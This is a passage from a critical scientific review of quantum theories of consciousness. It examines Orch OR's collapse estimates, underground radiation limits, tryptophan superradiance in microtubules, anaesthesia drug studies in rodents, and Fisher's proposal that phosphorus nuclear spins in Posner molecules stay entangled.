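where G is the gravitational constant, m = 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms is the mass of the nucleus and a = 2.5 femtometres is its radius. A tubulin dimer weighs as much as about 9,000 carbon nuclei, which makes roughly 10⁻⁴³ joules per dimer. A collapse after 25 milliseconds, one cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm, requires E = ħ/τ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, or about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose give 2 × 10¹⁰ and call their figures extremely rough. A collapse after 500 milliseconds needs only a twentieth of the energy, so about 10⁹ tubulins are enough.

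| Time to collapse | Tubulins needed | Neurons, if a million tubulins in each take part |
|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ seconds | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

Hameroff and Penrose note that 20,000 neurons agrees with other estimates of how many take part in a conscious moment, which run to tens of thousands. The agreement depends on the last column's figure of a million participating tubulins per neuron, which nobody has measured. They get that figure by assuming that each neuron has 10⁹ tubulins and that 0.1% of them take part. Hagan and colleagues also get a million, but they assumed that 10% take part, and their figures imply only 10⁷ tubulins per neuron. With 10⁹ tubulins per neuron and 10% taking part, 200 neurons would be enough.

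Tuszyński and colleagues asked how so small an energy could affect a protein. At body temperature, 4 × 10⁻³³ joules is about a trillionth of the thermal energy of a single molecule. (Hameroff and Penrose put E at 10⁻²⁹ joules when they discuss this objection, a value that doesn't fit their own rule.) Hameroff and Penrose reply that E is an uncertainty in the energy, which only sets the time of the collapse and doesn't drive anything. That answers the objection, but it also shows that the formula contributes little to the wider theory, because it gives only the average time of a collapse. It doesn't determine which outcome occurs, and that is the step Penrose needs to be non-computable.

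### The objections of 2009 and the revised theory

Early versions of Orch OR described the two states of tubulin as two shapes of the protein. In 2009 the chemists Laura McKemmish and Jeffrey Reimers, with three colleagues, published two papers against these versions. They summarised both in *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2013).

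A qubit must be able to pass back and forth between its states without leaving a trace in its surroundings. McKemmish's group found that tubulin changes shape through an irreversible chemical reaction, in which GTP loses a phosphate group and releases energy. Driving large numbers of tubulins through this reaction in sync would also use too much energy and produce too much heat.

Hameroff and Penrose accepted the point about energy and heat. They replied that tubulin need not change shape much, and conceded that their earlier descriptions and drawings had been misleading on this. In the 2014 restatement, the two states are opposite directions of a dipole formed by electrons in the protein's ring-shaped amino acids. An electron that shifts by a nanometre might move a nearby carbon nucleus by a few femtometres, which is enough for their collapse calculation. McKemmish and colleagues had also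 objected that the electrons in a single ring spread over the whole ring and so cannot switch between two positions. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, but said that the theory had always required at least two rings acting together.

Orch OR relied on Fröhlich's synchronised vibrations to keep the quantum state coherent. Reimers's group found that these vibrations would be extremely incoherent. Even their classical effects would appear only far from thermal equilibrium, with parts of the system above 500 kelvin (about 230 °C) while the rest was at room temperature.

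Hameroff and Penrose objected that Reimers had simulated a microtubule as a one-dimensional chain. An earlier two-dimensional simulation had produced peaks of vibration where other proteins attach to real microtubules. They also said that measurements of electrical resonances in single microtubules had superseded all such simulations. But neither result shows that the vibrations are quantum, because the match with the attachment sites indicates only where a vibration would be strongest, and classical objects resonate too.

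Reimers and colleagues also criticized the revised theory. The dipoles Hameroff and Penrose invoke come from the London force, an attraction between molecules caused by momentary fluctuations in their electrons. These fluctuations are not stable states that could represent 0 or 1. Quantum processes that involve moving electrons usually lose coherence within 10 femtoseconds to 30 picoseconds. Even the upper figure is about a billion times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. Hameroff and Penrose also proposed the magnetism of electron or nuclear spins as alternatives, but did not specify which nuclei or how the states would become entangled.

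The spin option also conflicts with the collapse rule, because E depends on how much mass moves and how far, and reversing a spin need not move any mass. Hameroff and Penrose favour electron spins over electric dipoles, but they concede that the effect of spins on the positions of nuclei is "less clear". If the nuclei don't move, the tubulin counts in the table no longer apply. Wiest and Puniani have since described the state in terms of electric dipoles again.

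The second large change in 2014 was to the duration of a collapse. Hameroff and Penrose had assumed that one collapse takes as long as one conscious moment, but they now suggested that it might take only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. They also suggested that the slower rhythms of consciousness might be beats, the pulsing produced when two nearly equal frequencies combine. Oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, for example, would produce beats at 40 hertz.

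This would ease the problem of coherence but make the state much larger. Under the collapse rule, a collapse time of 10⁻⁸ seconds requires about 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose put this at a billion neurons, or one percent of the brain, but at a million tubulins per neuron it would take half the brain. A 40-hertz beat also completes less than a millionth of a cycle in 10⁻⁸ seconds, so they have to assume that the collapse leaves behind a classical oscillation at the beat frequency. They call this modification of Penrose's rule tentative.

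### A search for radiation under Gran Sasso

Penrose's rule gives the lifetime of a superposition but does not describe how particles move during collapse. In Diósi's model, random disturbances constantly jostle every particle, whether or not it is in a superposition. Charged particles radiate when jostled, so ordinary matter should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays. Physicists can look for this radiation without preparing a large superposition.

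Its brightness depends on R₀, the width over which the mass of each particle is spread. The width can't be zero, because a mass concentrated at a point would make E infinite and every collapse instantaneous. Diósi treats R₀ as a free parameter that experiments can constrain. Penrose would set it to the spread of a nucleus's quantum state. In a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen, that spread is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres.

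Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for the radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under an Italian mountain whose rock cuts cosmic rays almost a million-fold (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021). The crystal was 8 centimetres across and shielded by layers of copper and lead. In about 62 days it recorded 576 events between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts. A simulation of the known radioactivity in the equipment predicted 506.

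The number of extra events should be 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ divided by R₀³, with R₀ in metres, so Penrose's width would have produced roughly 144,000. From the actual count, Donadi and colleagues concluded with 95% probability that R₀ is larger than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) report two later searches that set stricter limits. The Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, raised the minimum to about 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. In 2026 XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, raised it to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, more than eight times the Gran Sasso limit.

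Donadi and colleagues wrote that Penrose's proposal was ruled out in its present formulation. Curceanu and colleagues, three of whom worked on the experiment, now make the narrower claim that the data exclude the combination of Diósi's jostling with Penrose's width. The data still allow Diósi's model if R₀ is larger than the XENONnT limit, and may also allow models in which the jostling is weaker at high frequencies. Penrose's rule for the lifetime remains untested, because it does not by itself predict any radiation.

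### What the bound does to Orch OR

In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Curceanu and two colleagues applied the Gran Sasso result to microtubules. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (McQueen, 2023) explains that a wider R₀ means less radiation but also a smaller E. If a nucleus's mass is spread over 54,000 femtometres, moving it by 2.5 femtometres leaves the two arrangements almost identical. Collapse in 25 milliseconds would then require 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, but the brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons, and that much tubulin would weigh more than 70 kilograms. *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (Physics World, 2022) reports the group's conclusion that Orch OR is "highly implausible" when combined with the simplest collapse model.

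McQueen, a philosopher, accepts the result but points out that nobody had proposed this combination. Collapse is gradual in Diósi's model, whereas in Penrose's it is instantaneous and works backwards in time. After a collapse of Penrose's kind, the particle has always been close to where it ended up, so nothing jolts it and it does not radiate. Penrose has no exact mathematics for this yet, but McQueen thinks it is reasonable to wait, since the collapse models that do have equations have their own problems, including tension with relativity.

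Even if collapse produces no radiation, Orch OR has a problem with the width it assumes for nuclei. Hameroff and Penrose's count of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins treats each nucleus as a ball 2.5 femtometres in radius. Penrose's own prescription uses the spread of the nucleus's position, which is about 2,000 times larger even in cold germanium and is unlikely to be smaller in a warm protein. For such small shifts E falls with the cube of the width, so scaling down the 2022 figure gives roughly 3 × 10²⁰ tubulins, more than the 10²⁰ or so in the whole brain by Hameroff and Penrose's numbers. They acknowledge a large uncertainty about how smeared out the nuclei are. A larger shift would raise E again, but their defence against Tegmark needs the shift to be a few femtometres.

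A direct test of Penrose's rule would put a fairly heavy object in two places at once and time the collapse. Penrose and others proposed doing this with a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, which should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds, but nobody has managed it. The 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a comparable Orch OR event weigh about 4 × 10⁻¹² kilograms. Physicists have put vibrations of about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms of diamond into a superposition at room temperature, with the atoms displaced by far more than Orch OR requires, but it lasted only about 10⁻¹² seconds. Orch OR would lose its collapse mechanism if the mirror stayed in two places for much longer than the rule allows. If the mirror collapsed in the predicted time, Penrose would have been right about gravity, but he and Hameroff would still have to show that microtubules can hold such a state.

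## Experiments on microtubules and anaesthesia

No one has observed a microtubule in a superposition of the kind that Orch OR requires. The theory's defenders rely on indirect evidence, most of it from two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers shine ultraviolet light on microtubules and record how the protein absorbs, transfers and re-emits the energy. In the other, they give animals a drug that binds to microtubules and test whether this makes an anaesthetic less effective.

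### Light from tryptophan

Tryptophan, one of the amino acids in proteins, absorbs ultraviolet light with a wavelength near 280 nanometres and re-emits some of the energy as light of a longer wavelength. Each tubulin dimer has eight tryptophans, so one turn of a microtubule, with its 13 dimers, has 104. Thousands of tryptophans fit within one wavelength of the ultraviolet light.

Molecules this close together can share an excitation. Suppose one photon excites a pair of tryptophans, leaving them in the state (|10⟩ + |01⟩)/√2, where 1 marks the excited molecule. Each molecule contributes 1/√2 to the emitted wave. The contributions add up to √2, and squaring that gives an emission rate of 2γ, where γ is the rate of a lone tryptophan. If the plus sign is a minus, the contributions cancel and the pair emits nothing. For N tryptophans packed closely in an ideal arrangement, the fastest state emits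 at Nγ. States that emit faster than a lone tryptophan are called superradiant, and slower ones are called subradiant. The rates of all N states always add up to Nγ, so a strongly superradiant state has to come with many subradiant ones.

Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, calculated that microtubules should have superradiant states. They looked for a sign of them in the quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed photons that a sample gives back as light:

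QY = Γ / (Γ + Γₙᵣ)

Here Γ is the rate at which the excitation leaves as light, and Γₙᵣ is the rate at which it is lost in other ways, such as heat. By their figures, a lone tryptophan in water would take 1.9 nanoseconds to emit light, but the other losses take only about 0.3 nanoseconds, so it emits about one photon for every eight it absorbs. Superradiance should raise this fraction, because a bright state emits faster and leaves less time for the other losses.

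The group bought tubulin and ready-made microtubules from pig brains, dissolved them at room temperature and averaged the results of five fresh solutions of each. The microtubules were about 2 micrometres long, so each contained roughly 26,000 tryptophans. Other amino acids account for about half of the absorption at 280 nanometres, so the group corrected for their share and repeated the measurement at 295 nanometres, where almost all the absorption is by tryptophan. Microtubules also scatter light, which makes their absorption look larger than it is. The microtubule figures below are averages of an upper and a lower limit for that effect.

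| Sample | Tryptophans | Yield at 280 nm | Yield at 295 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 1 | 12.4 ± 1.1% | 11.4 ± 1.1% |
| Tubulin dimer | 8 | 10.6 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 1.3% |
| Microtubule | about 26,000 | 17.6 ± 2.1% | 14.7 ± 1.6% |

The yield dropped slightly from free tryptophan to the dimer, then rose by 66% from the dimer to the microtubule, or by 35% at the cleaner wavelength. The group measured only these three sizes because scattered light and impurities ruled out anything larger. It simulated larger structures, including centrioles, which are barrels of 27 microtubules that help to organise a cell, and the bundles of microtubules inside axons. In a centriole, the brightest simulated state emits about 4,000 times faster than a lone tryptophan. In the largest bundles, it emits almost 7,000 times faster, a figure the group extrapolated.

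Wiest and Puniani call this decisive experimental evidence of collective quantum effects in microtubules, and add that the effect gets stronger as the structure gets larger. The curve they reprint to show this comes from one of the simulations. Babcock and colleagues are more careful, and write that measurements of how quickly the fluorescence fades are needed alongside the yields.

That caution is warranted, because a yield is a ratio of rates. For the yield to rise from 10.6% to 17.6%, either tryptophans must emit 1.8 times faster or the other losses must shrink by 44%, and only measuring how fast the fluorescence fades could show which happened. Babcock and colleagues think smaller losses unlikely, since the losses seem to grow when tryptophan becomes part of a dimer. But they also cite yields for tryptophan in various proteins that range from a tenth of its yield in water to nearly three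 times as much. A tryptophan's immediate surroundings can therefore change its yield by much more than the experiment found, and joining dimers into a microtubule changes those surroundings.

The yield also reveals little about how bright the brightest states are. In the simulations, the group gave the tryptophans random differences in energy, about as large as the thermal energy at room temperature. The brightest state of a centriole then fell from about 3,600 times the normal rate to about 20 times, while the predicted yield hardly changed. Babcock and colleagues present this as evidence that the yield is robust, but it also means that a raised yield can't show whether a microtubule in warm water has a state thousands of times brighter than normal or only 20 times brighter.

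### One photon shared by many molecules

Even if measurements of the fading confirm superradiance, it would still be unclear whether describing it requires quantum physics. Two radio antennas that oscillate in step produce twice the field of one, and so radiate four times the power, but they hold only twice the energy, so they lose it twice as fast. If they oscillate in opposite directions, their fields cancel and they don't radiate. These are the same rates as for the two tryptophans above, and for a single excitation the match extends to any number of molecules. Quantum physics still explains why tryptophan absorbs at 280 nanometres, but that is the chemistry claim, which is true of everything in the brain. Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, a review sympathetic to quantum microtubules, notes that two other reviews from the same year leave open whether classical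 photophysics would account for the signals.

Sharing a photon among tryptophans also falls far short of quantum computation. A general state of N qubits has 2ᴺ weights, but a single excitation shared among N tryptophans has only N, one for each tryptophan where it might be found. That is why Babcock and colleagues could calculate the states of a centriole with 112,320 tryptophans on a classical computer. If microtubules did process information through such shared excitations, a machine could copy the process with modest computing resources, and link 5 of the quantum objection would fail.

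The timescales do not fit either. Babcock and colleagues' model has bright states that emit within hundreds of femtoseconds and dark states that would take tens of seconds if they lost energy only by emitting light. But dark states also lose energy in other ways, and at the rate the group uses for tryptophan in water, these losses would end a dark state in about 0.3 nanoseconds. A neuron's spike lasts more than three million times longer.

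The brain also has very little ultraviolet light. A photon of 280 nanometres carries about 170 times the thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, so heat practically never excites a tryptophan. Some chemical reactions involving oxygen give off extremely faint light, and Babcock and colleagues suggest that superradiance might protect cells by re-emitting the energy of this light before it does damage. They concede that the connection between metabolism, this light and tryptophan is far from clear. Wiest and Puniani propose that axons guide the light between neurons and so entangle the neurons' microtubules. No experiment has tested this. The entanglement would also involve excited tryptophans, whereas Orch OR stores information in the dipoles of tubulin that has not absorbed a photon.

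### How far the energy travels

Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Penrose and Hameroff, measured how far an excitation travels in a microtubule before it dies out (*Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, 2023). They built microtubules containing different amounts of a dye that takes energy from nearby excited tryptophans. The more dye a microtubule contained, the sooner its tryptophans stopped glowing. From the size of this effect, they calculated that an excitation travels about 6.6 nanometres in a microtubule, compared with 4 nanometres in free tubulin. A tubulin dimer is 8 nanometres long, so the energy typically travels less than the length of one dimer.

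Still, 6.6 nanometres was further than expected. When Kalra and colleagues used the standard theory to simulate excitations hopping at random among tryptophans and tyrosines (another amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light), they got 1.5 nanometres. They suggest that the molecules may be too close together for the theory's approximations to hold, that the surrounding protein may alter the forces between them, or that several molecules may share an excitation. Only shared excitations would involve superposition, and the experiment couldn't single them out. The 6.6 nanometres was itself calculated using equations for diffusion, which is what random hopping produces.

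When the group added anaesthetics, etomidate cut the distance to 5.6 nanometres, a reduction of 15%, and isoflurane cut it to 5.8, a reduction of 12%. Picrotoxin, which overexcites the brain and causes convulsions, also reduced the transfer of energy to the dye, as the anaesthetics did, though they shut the brain down. The effect therefore does not track consciousness. In computer models, the two anaesthetics bound only weakly to tubulin, at 16 different places, none of them clearly the main binding site. Kalra and colleagues attribute the shorter distances to a change in how the protein screens electrical forces, and think living things are unlikely to use tubulin's ability to collect light.

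Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, simulated the entanglement among the eight tryptophans of a dimer when they share an excitation. If the dimer starts in its brightest state, the entanglement briefly peaks and disappears within a few nanoseconds. If it starts in its dimmest state, the entanglement persists for the full 80 nanoseconds of the simulation. The simulation includes only losses through light, so adding the other losses that Babcock and colleagues include would shorten both times. Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock do not assume that neurons compute with ultraviolet excitations. They claim only that if something excites a tryptophan, the starting state determines whether the energy escapes quickly or lingers.

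Nobody has measured how long a superposition lasts in a microtubule. Echternach estimates 2 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds by starting from Tegmark's 10⁻¹³ seconds and allowing for the unusually strong screening that other researchers found in water trapped in narrow channels between boron nitride and graphite. The calculation multiplies Tegmark's time by 194, which assumes that Tegmark had already included the screening of ordinary water, but he had not included any screening. With Hagan and colleagues' formula, in which the time grows in proportion to the screening, the trapped water would give about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, still ten million times shorter than a spike. Echternach proposes measuring the duration with two-dimensional electronic spectroscopy, which uses sequences of very short laser pulses and can record coherence directly.

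For now, the light experiments bear mainly on link 1, since they make it plausible that tryptophans in purified microtubules share excitations under an ultraviolet lamp. The lifetimes count against link 2. For link 3, Khan and colleagues, whose rat study comes next, cite work on cultured neurons by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which reported that microtubule oscillations at millions to billions of cycles per second correlated with spikes better than the membrane's voltage did. But classical objects also oscillate, and a correlation does not show that the oscillations cause the spikes. Echternach also notes that the group's electrical measurements on microtubules have not yet been independently replicated.

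### Eight rats and epothilone B

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested whether a microtubule drug changes the response to isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas. Epothilone B is a cancer drug that binds to microtubules and keeps them from coming apart, and it enters the brain more easily than older drugs of its type. One motive for the study was a report that breast cancer patients who had received taxanes, another family of microtubule-stabilising drugs, needed more opioid painkillers during surgery than other patients and had a stronger rise in blood pressure when the surgeon cut. But the two groups did not differ significantly in heart rate or in the amount of anaesthetic they received.

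The study, done in Michael Wiest's department at Wellesley College, used eight male rats. In each session, a rat breathed 4% isoflurane while the researchers timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex, meaning that it could not get back on its feet within 30 seconds of being turned over. Each rat first had three to six control sessions, with an injection after each timing. The last of these injections contained 0.75 milligrams of epothilone B per kilogram of body weight, and the earlier ones contained only the solvent. The rat then had eight to eleven more sessions over the next three weeks. Two of the rats got a second dose after 14 days. The people doing the timing did not know which injection a rat had received.

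After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds, p = 0.0016). Seven of the eight took longer. The difference was 1.9 times the typical spread between rats (Cohen's d), which is very large by the usual standards.

The weakness is that every drug session came after every control session, so anything else that changed over those weeks could have produced the delay. The most likely alternative is tolerance, since animals that breathe an anaesthetic repeatedly can become less sensitive to it. Khan and colleagues estimated the tolerance from pairs of control sessions two days apart, the same spacing as in the drug phase. The time rose by 2.5 seconds per day, or 40 seconds over 16 days. They call this estimate conservative and conclude that tolerance cannot explain the whole 69-second delay.

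The data do not support so firm a conclusion. The estimate comes from only 20 pairs of sessions, and its confidence interval, from a fall of 10.5 seconds per day to a rise of 14.5, includes the rise of 4.3 seconds per day that would be enough to produce the entire effect. Without eight outliers from the drug phase, the confidence interval for the delay is 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance of 40 seconds could account for nearly all of it.

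Khan and colleagues also tracked four rats that never received the drug, with mixed results. At first their times rose by only about 1 second per day and tended to fall between sessions two days apart. But after roughly 70 days of sessions, their times were 69 seconds longer than at the start. When the sessions resumed after a 41-day break, now 2.65 days apart on average, the times rose by 4.5 seconds per day, or 72 seconds over 16 days. The treated rats' times rose at the same rate after epothilone B. The four untreated rats were older, more than twice as heavy and had breathed far more isoflurane, so they are a poor match for the treated ones. A second group of young rats, given only the solvent on the same schedule, would have shown whether the drug caused the rise.

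### Mice on three microtubule drugs

*Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (Li, You and colleagues, 2025), a study at Massachusetts General Hospital, did have separate control groups. The researchers gave groups of 11 or 12 male mice repeated doses of a drug for two to five weeks, and gave the control mice salt water. A day after the last dose, they raised the concentration of isoflurane by 0.1 percentage points every 15 minutes and noted when each mouse lost its righting reflex. From this they calculated the EC50, the concentration at which half the mice have lost the reflex. A lower EC50 means that the mice are more sensitive.

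| Drug | Action on microtubules | EC50 with drug | EC50 with salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Vinblastine | Breaks down | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Indirect, through other proteins | 1.16% | 0.97% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study, had the opposite effect in mice, reducing the isoflurane they needed by 23%. Vinblastine had almost exactly the same effect as epothilone D, although it breaks microtubules apart and epothilone D stabilises them. Paclitaxel, a stabiliser from the taxane family, made mice slightly resistant to isoflurane. If microtubule stability determined sensitivity to isoflurane, the two stabilisers should have shifted it in the same direction, and vinblastine in the other.

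Differences in dosing and measurement might explain some of the conflict between the studies. The rats received one or two doses, while the mice received 14 daily doses of epothilone D totalling 28 milligrams per kilogram. At 4% isoflurane, several times the concentration needed to anaesthetise a mouse, the time to lose the reflex depends partly on how quickly the gas reaches the brain, which in turn depends on breathing and blood flow. Raising the concentration slowly, in 15-minute steps, gives the gas time to spread and comes closer to measuring the brain's sensitivity. When Li and colleagues timed mice at a fixed 1.2%, those on epothilone D tended to go under sooner than the controls, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

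The mouse study also has flaws. Epothilone D and paclitaxel do not dissolve well in water, so the mice given these drugs also received small amounts of ethanol or other solvents, which the control mice did not. Mice on paclitaxel weighed less on average than their controls. Vinblastine and paclitaxel enter the brain poorly, so vinblastine's large effect may come from elsewhere in the body. Mice on vinblastine also woke up sooner than controls, although animals that are more sensitive to an anaesthetic would normally wake up later. Li and colleagues write that further studies are needed to establish a causal relationship between microtubules and the action of anaesthetics.

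### Ordinary ways for microtubules to matter

Wiest reads the rat result as confirming that isoflurane causes unconsciousness partly by acting on microtubules, and he and Puniani list it among their evidence for Orch OR. Li and colleagues also regard their results in mice as support for microtubules as a target of anaesthetics. Both studies do suggest some connection, since drugs that bind to microtubules seem to change how animals respond to isoflurane. But the changes were in opposite directions, and neither experiment involved a quantum state.

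Khan and colleagues argue that their result still favours Orch OR, because that theory predicted a role for microtubules while classical theories of consciousness make no prediction about particular molecules. The result does support Orch OR, but only a little, because there are many reasons to expect it that don't involve quantum effects. Neurons move vesicles, mitochondria (which supply their energy) and the parts of their synapses along microtubules. Weeks of treatment with a drug that alters microtubules could change how strongly neurons signal to one another, and so how much isoflurane it takes to silence them.

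Each step of this explanation has some independent support. According to *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals*, isoflurane is known mainly for strengthening GABA-A receptors, which sit at synapses and inhibit neurons. Khan and colleagues cite studies in which isoflurane weakened synapses by acting on a protein involved in releasing vesicles, or by slowing mitochondria. *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4* (Quintana, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) notes that worms and children with certain mitochondrial defects can be unusually sensitive to anaesthetic gases. Anaesthetics in turn affect microtubules. According to *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia*, several of them make cells attach extra phosphate groups to tau, a protein that steadies microtubules.

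Sensitivity to anaesthetics can also change for many reasons. *Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia* reports that mice without microglia, the brain's immune cells, take longer to lose consciousness and wake up sooner, but this does not show that microglia are the physical basis of consciousness. Morphine, which acts on opioid receptors, produced the strongest resistance in Li and colleagues' mice.

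Khan and colleagues point to other evidence for a special role of microtubules. In one computer model, the potency of eight anaesthetics matched how strongly each disturbed fast vibrations in tubulin. But researchers have known for more than a century that an anaesthetic's potency rises with its solubility in oil. Tubulin, like many proteins, has oily pockets, and any effect that depends on how well a molecule settles into such a pocket will tend to correlate with potency. Khan and colleagues also count Kalra and colleagues' finding as a confirmed prediction of Orch OR, without mentioning that picrotoxin had the same effect. The xenon isotope experiments they cite concern nuclear spins and do not single out microtubules.

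The anaesthesia experiments changed the microtubules without observing any quantum state in them, so they do not show that such a state affects spiking, as link 3 requires. A better test would combine the two lines of work. Echternach suggests measuring the fluorescence of microtubules at several concentrations of different anaesthetics, to see whether more potent drugs reduce the signal more and whether it recovers once the drug is washed out. Picrotoxin and other drugs that do not cause unconsciousness would be essential controls.

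Even a clear positive result would not be evidence for link 4. Khan and colleagues mention that anaesthetics also stop movement in plants and single-celled organisms, so an effect on a structure that all these organisms share need not be specific to thought. Researchers use a rat's righting reflex as a stand-in for consciousness, but it does not measure how well the animal can reason.

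## Nuclear spins, radical pairs and the claim of entanglement in brain scans

Tegmark's calculations, and most replies to them, concern electric charge. An ion exerts a force on every charged particle nearby, so its position soon leaves a trace in its surroundings. Flipping the spin of an atomic nucleus moves no charge or mass, so a water molecule that hits the atom bounces off the same way whether the spin points up or down. The collision therefore barely disturbs a superposition of the two. Only magnetic fields, and for some nuclei electric fields, act on the spin, and in tissue they act slowly. Fisher chose nuclear spins for this reason.

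### Why phosphorus

A nucleus can have a spin of 0, 1/2, 1, 3/2 and so on, depending on the isotope. Nuclei with a spin above 1/2 have a slightly uneven distribution of charge, so both electric and magnetic fields can turn them. According to Fisher, lithium-7 (spin 3/2) dissolved in water loses a superposition in about 10 seconds, while lithium-6 (spin 1), whose charge is much more even, can keep one for up to five minutes. Nuclei with spin 1/2 respond only to magnetic fields, and among the common elements and ions of living tissue only hydrogen and phosphorus have them.

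Phosphorus moves around the body as phosphate, one phosphorus atom surrounded by four oxygens. A phosphate ion in water loses its spin state in about a second, because it usually carries a hydrogen nucleus whose spin disturbs the phosphorus. Fisher therefore proposed that the phosphorus is held in a cluster without hydrogen, the Posner molecule, Ca₉(PO₄)₆. It is about a nanometre across, and chemists regard it as a building block of bone mineral. Nearly all calcium and oxygen nuclei have zero spin, so they do not disturb the phosphorus.

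Hydrogen nuclei in the surrounding water still produce a magnetic field inside the cluster, strong enough to turn a phosphorus spin about 1,000 times a second. A steady disturbance of that size would end a superposition in about a millisecond. But the cluster tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so the field keeps changing direction. During one tumble the spin makes only about 10⁻⁸ of a turn, and the next nudge goes in a random direction. Random nudges add up with the square root of their number, so it takes about 10¹⁶ of them to turn the spin substantially. The coherence time is therefore

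t ≈ f_rot / f_dip² ≈ 10¹¹ / (10³)² = 10⁵ seconds

or about a day, where f_rot is the rate of tumbling and f_dip the rate at which the field turns the spin.

### From an enzyme to a synapse

Some reactions that release energy in cells produce pyrophosphate, which consists of two phosphates sharing an oxygen. The enzyme pyrophosphatase splits it, and Fisher argues that this entangles the two phosphorus nuclei.

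His argument starts from the rule that the ion's full state must change sign when its two identical nuclei trade places. The entangled spin state (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2, called the singlet, changes sign by itself. The other three spin states, the triplets, do not, so the rotational part of the ion's state has to change sign instead. In Fisher's model, the ion must make a quarter turn, either clockwise or anticlockwise, before the enzyme can cut it. The two routes reinforce each other for a singlet but cancel for a triplet, which therefore cannot make the turn. The enzyme cuts only singlets, so the two phosphates drift off with their spins entangled.

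*Quantum Indistinguishability in Chemical Reactions* (2017) describes a partial precedent. Chemists can prepare hydrogen molecules in the singlet state and break them apart in a reaction, which yields two hydrogen nuclei with entangled spins. The chemists supply the singlets, whereas Fisher's proposal requires the enzyme to select them from a mixture.

Calcium ions outside the cell then gather the phosphates into clusters called Posner molecules. If the two phosphates from one pyrophosphate end up in different clusters, those clusters are entangled. Fisher proposes that the clusters enter neurons when synapses recycle their vesicles. After a vesicle releases its glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter, the neuron pulls it back in along with some of the fluid outside. The inside of the vesicle turns acidic and the clusters break apart. A protein called VGLUT, which normally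 loads glutamate into vesicles, might then carry the phosphates into the cell, where they could form new clusters. This route could destroy the entanglement, because the phosphates spend part of it outside any cluster, where their spin states last only about a second, and enter a cell that already contains plenty of ordinary phosphate.

In the last step, nuclear spins affect chemical binding. An ideal Posner molecule looks the same after a third of a turn. Fisher sorts the states of its six phosphorus spins into three types, labeled σ = 0, +1 and −1, by how they change under that turn. He calculates that when two Posner molecules stick together, they bind chemically only if their σ values add up to zero. A bound pair can no longer tumble, and it melts more easily, releasing 18 calcium ions that help trigger further glutamate release. If Posner molecules in one neuron are entangled with those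 in another, binding in the first neuron changes the odds of binding in the second.

Clusters with random spins would also bind. Of the 64 spin states of a cluster, 24 have σ = 0 and 20 have each of the other values, so two random clusters meet the condition about 34% of the time. In Fisher's scheme, entanglement adds a correlation between calcium releases in different places. Neurons that share inputs also fire together, so correlated firing would not by itself show entanglement. The eighteen ions from one pair of clusters are few compared with the thousands of ions or messenger molecules that Koch and Hepp count in a single synaptic transmission, so many pairs would have to melt at about the same time.

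### How long the clusters stay entangled

Fisher later raised his estimate from one day to 21 days. In 2018, Player and Hore showed in *Posner qubits* that he had left out the largest disturbance, which comes from the cluster's own six phosphorus nuclei. These nuclei are small magnets about half a nanometre apart, and as the cluster tumbles they disturb one another far more than the water does. Including this effect cuts the lifetime of a singlet shared between two clusters to at most 37 minutes.

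Player and Hore expect the real figure to be much lower. Anything that slows the tumbling shortens the lifetime. A cluster would tumble more slowly if it stuck to a protein, a membrane or another cluster, and Fisher's last step requires clusters to stick together. Dissolved oxygen is magnetic and would disturb the spins. A cluster might also swap a phosphate with the surrounding fluid, which would replace an entangled nucleus with a random one.

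The pair can also lose its entanglement without any outside disturbance. The standard measure is the probability of finding the two nuclei in the singlet state. This probability starts at 1 and is 1/4 for random spins, and in these simulations the pair counts as entangled only while the probability exceeds 1/2. The nuclei in each cluster interact weakly through the electrons between them, which spreads the spin state of the original pair among all twelve nuclei. In Player and Hore's simulation, the probability falls to 1/4 within a second and only occasionally rises back above 1/2. Some entanglement among larger groups of nuclei may persist, but whether the binding reaction could respond to it depends on chemistry that nobody has worked out.

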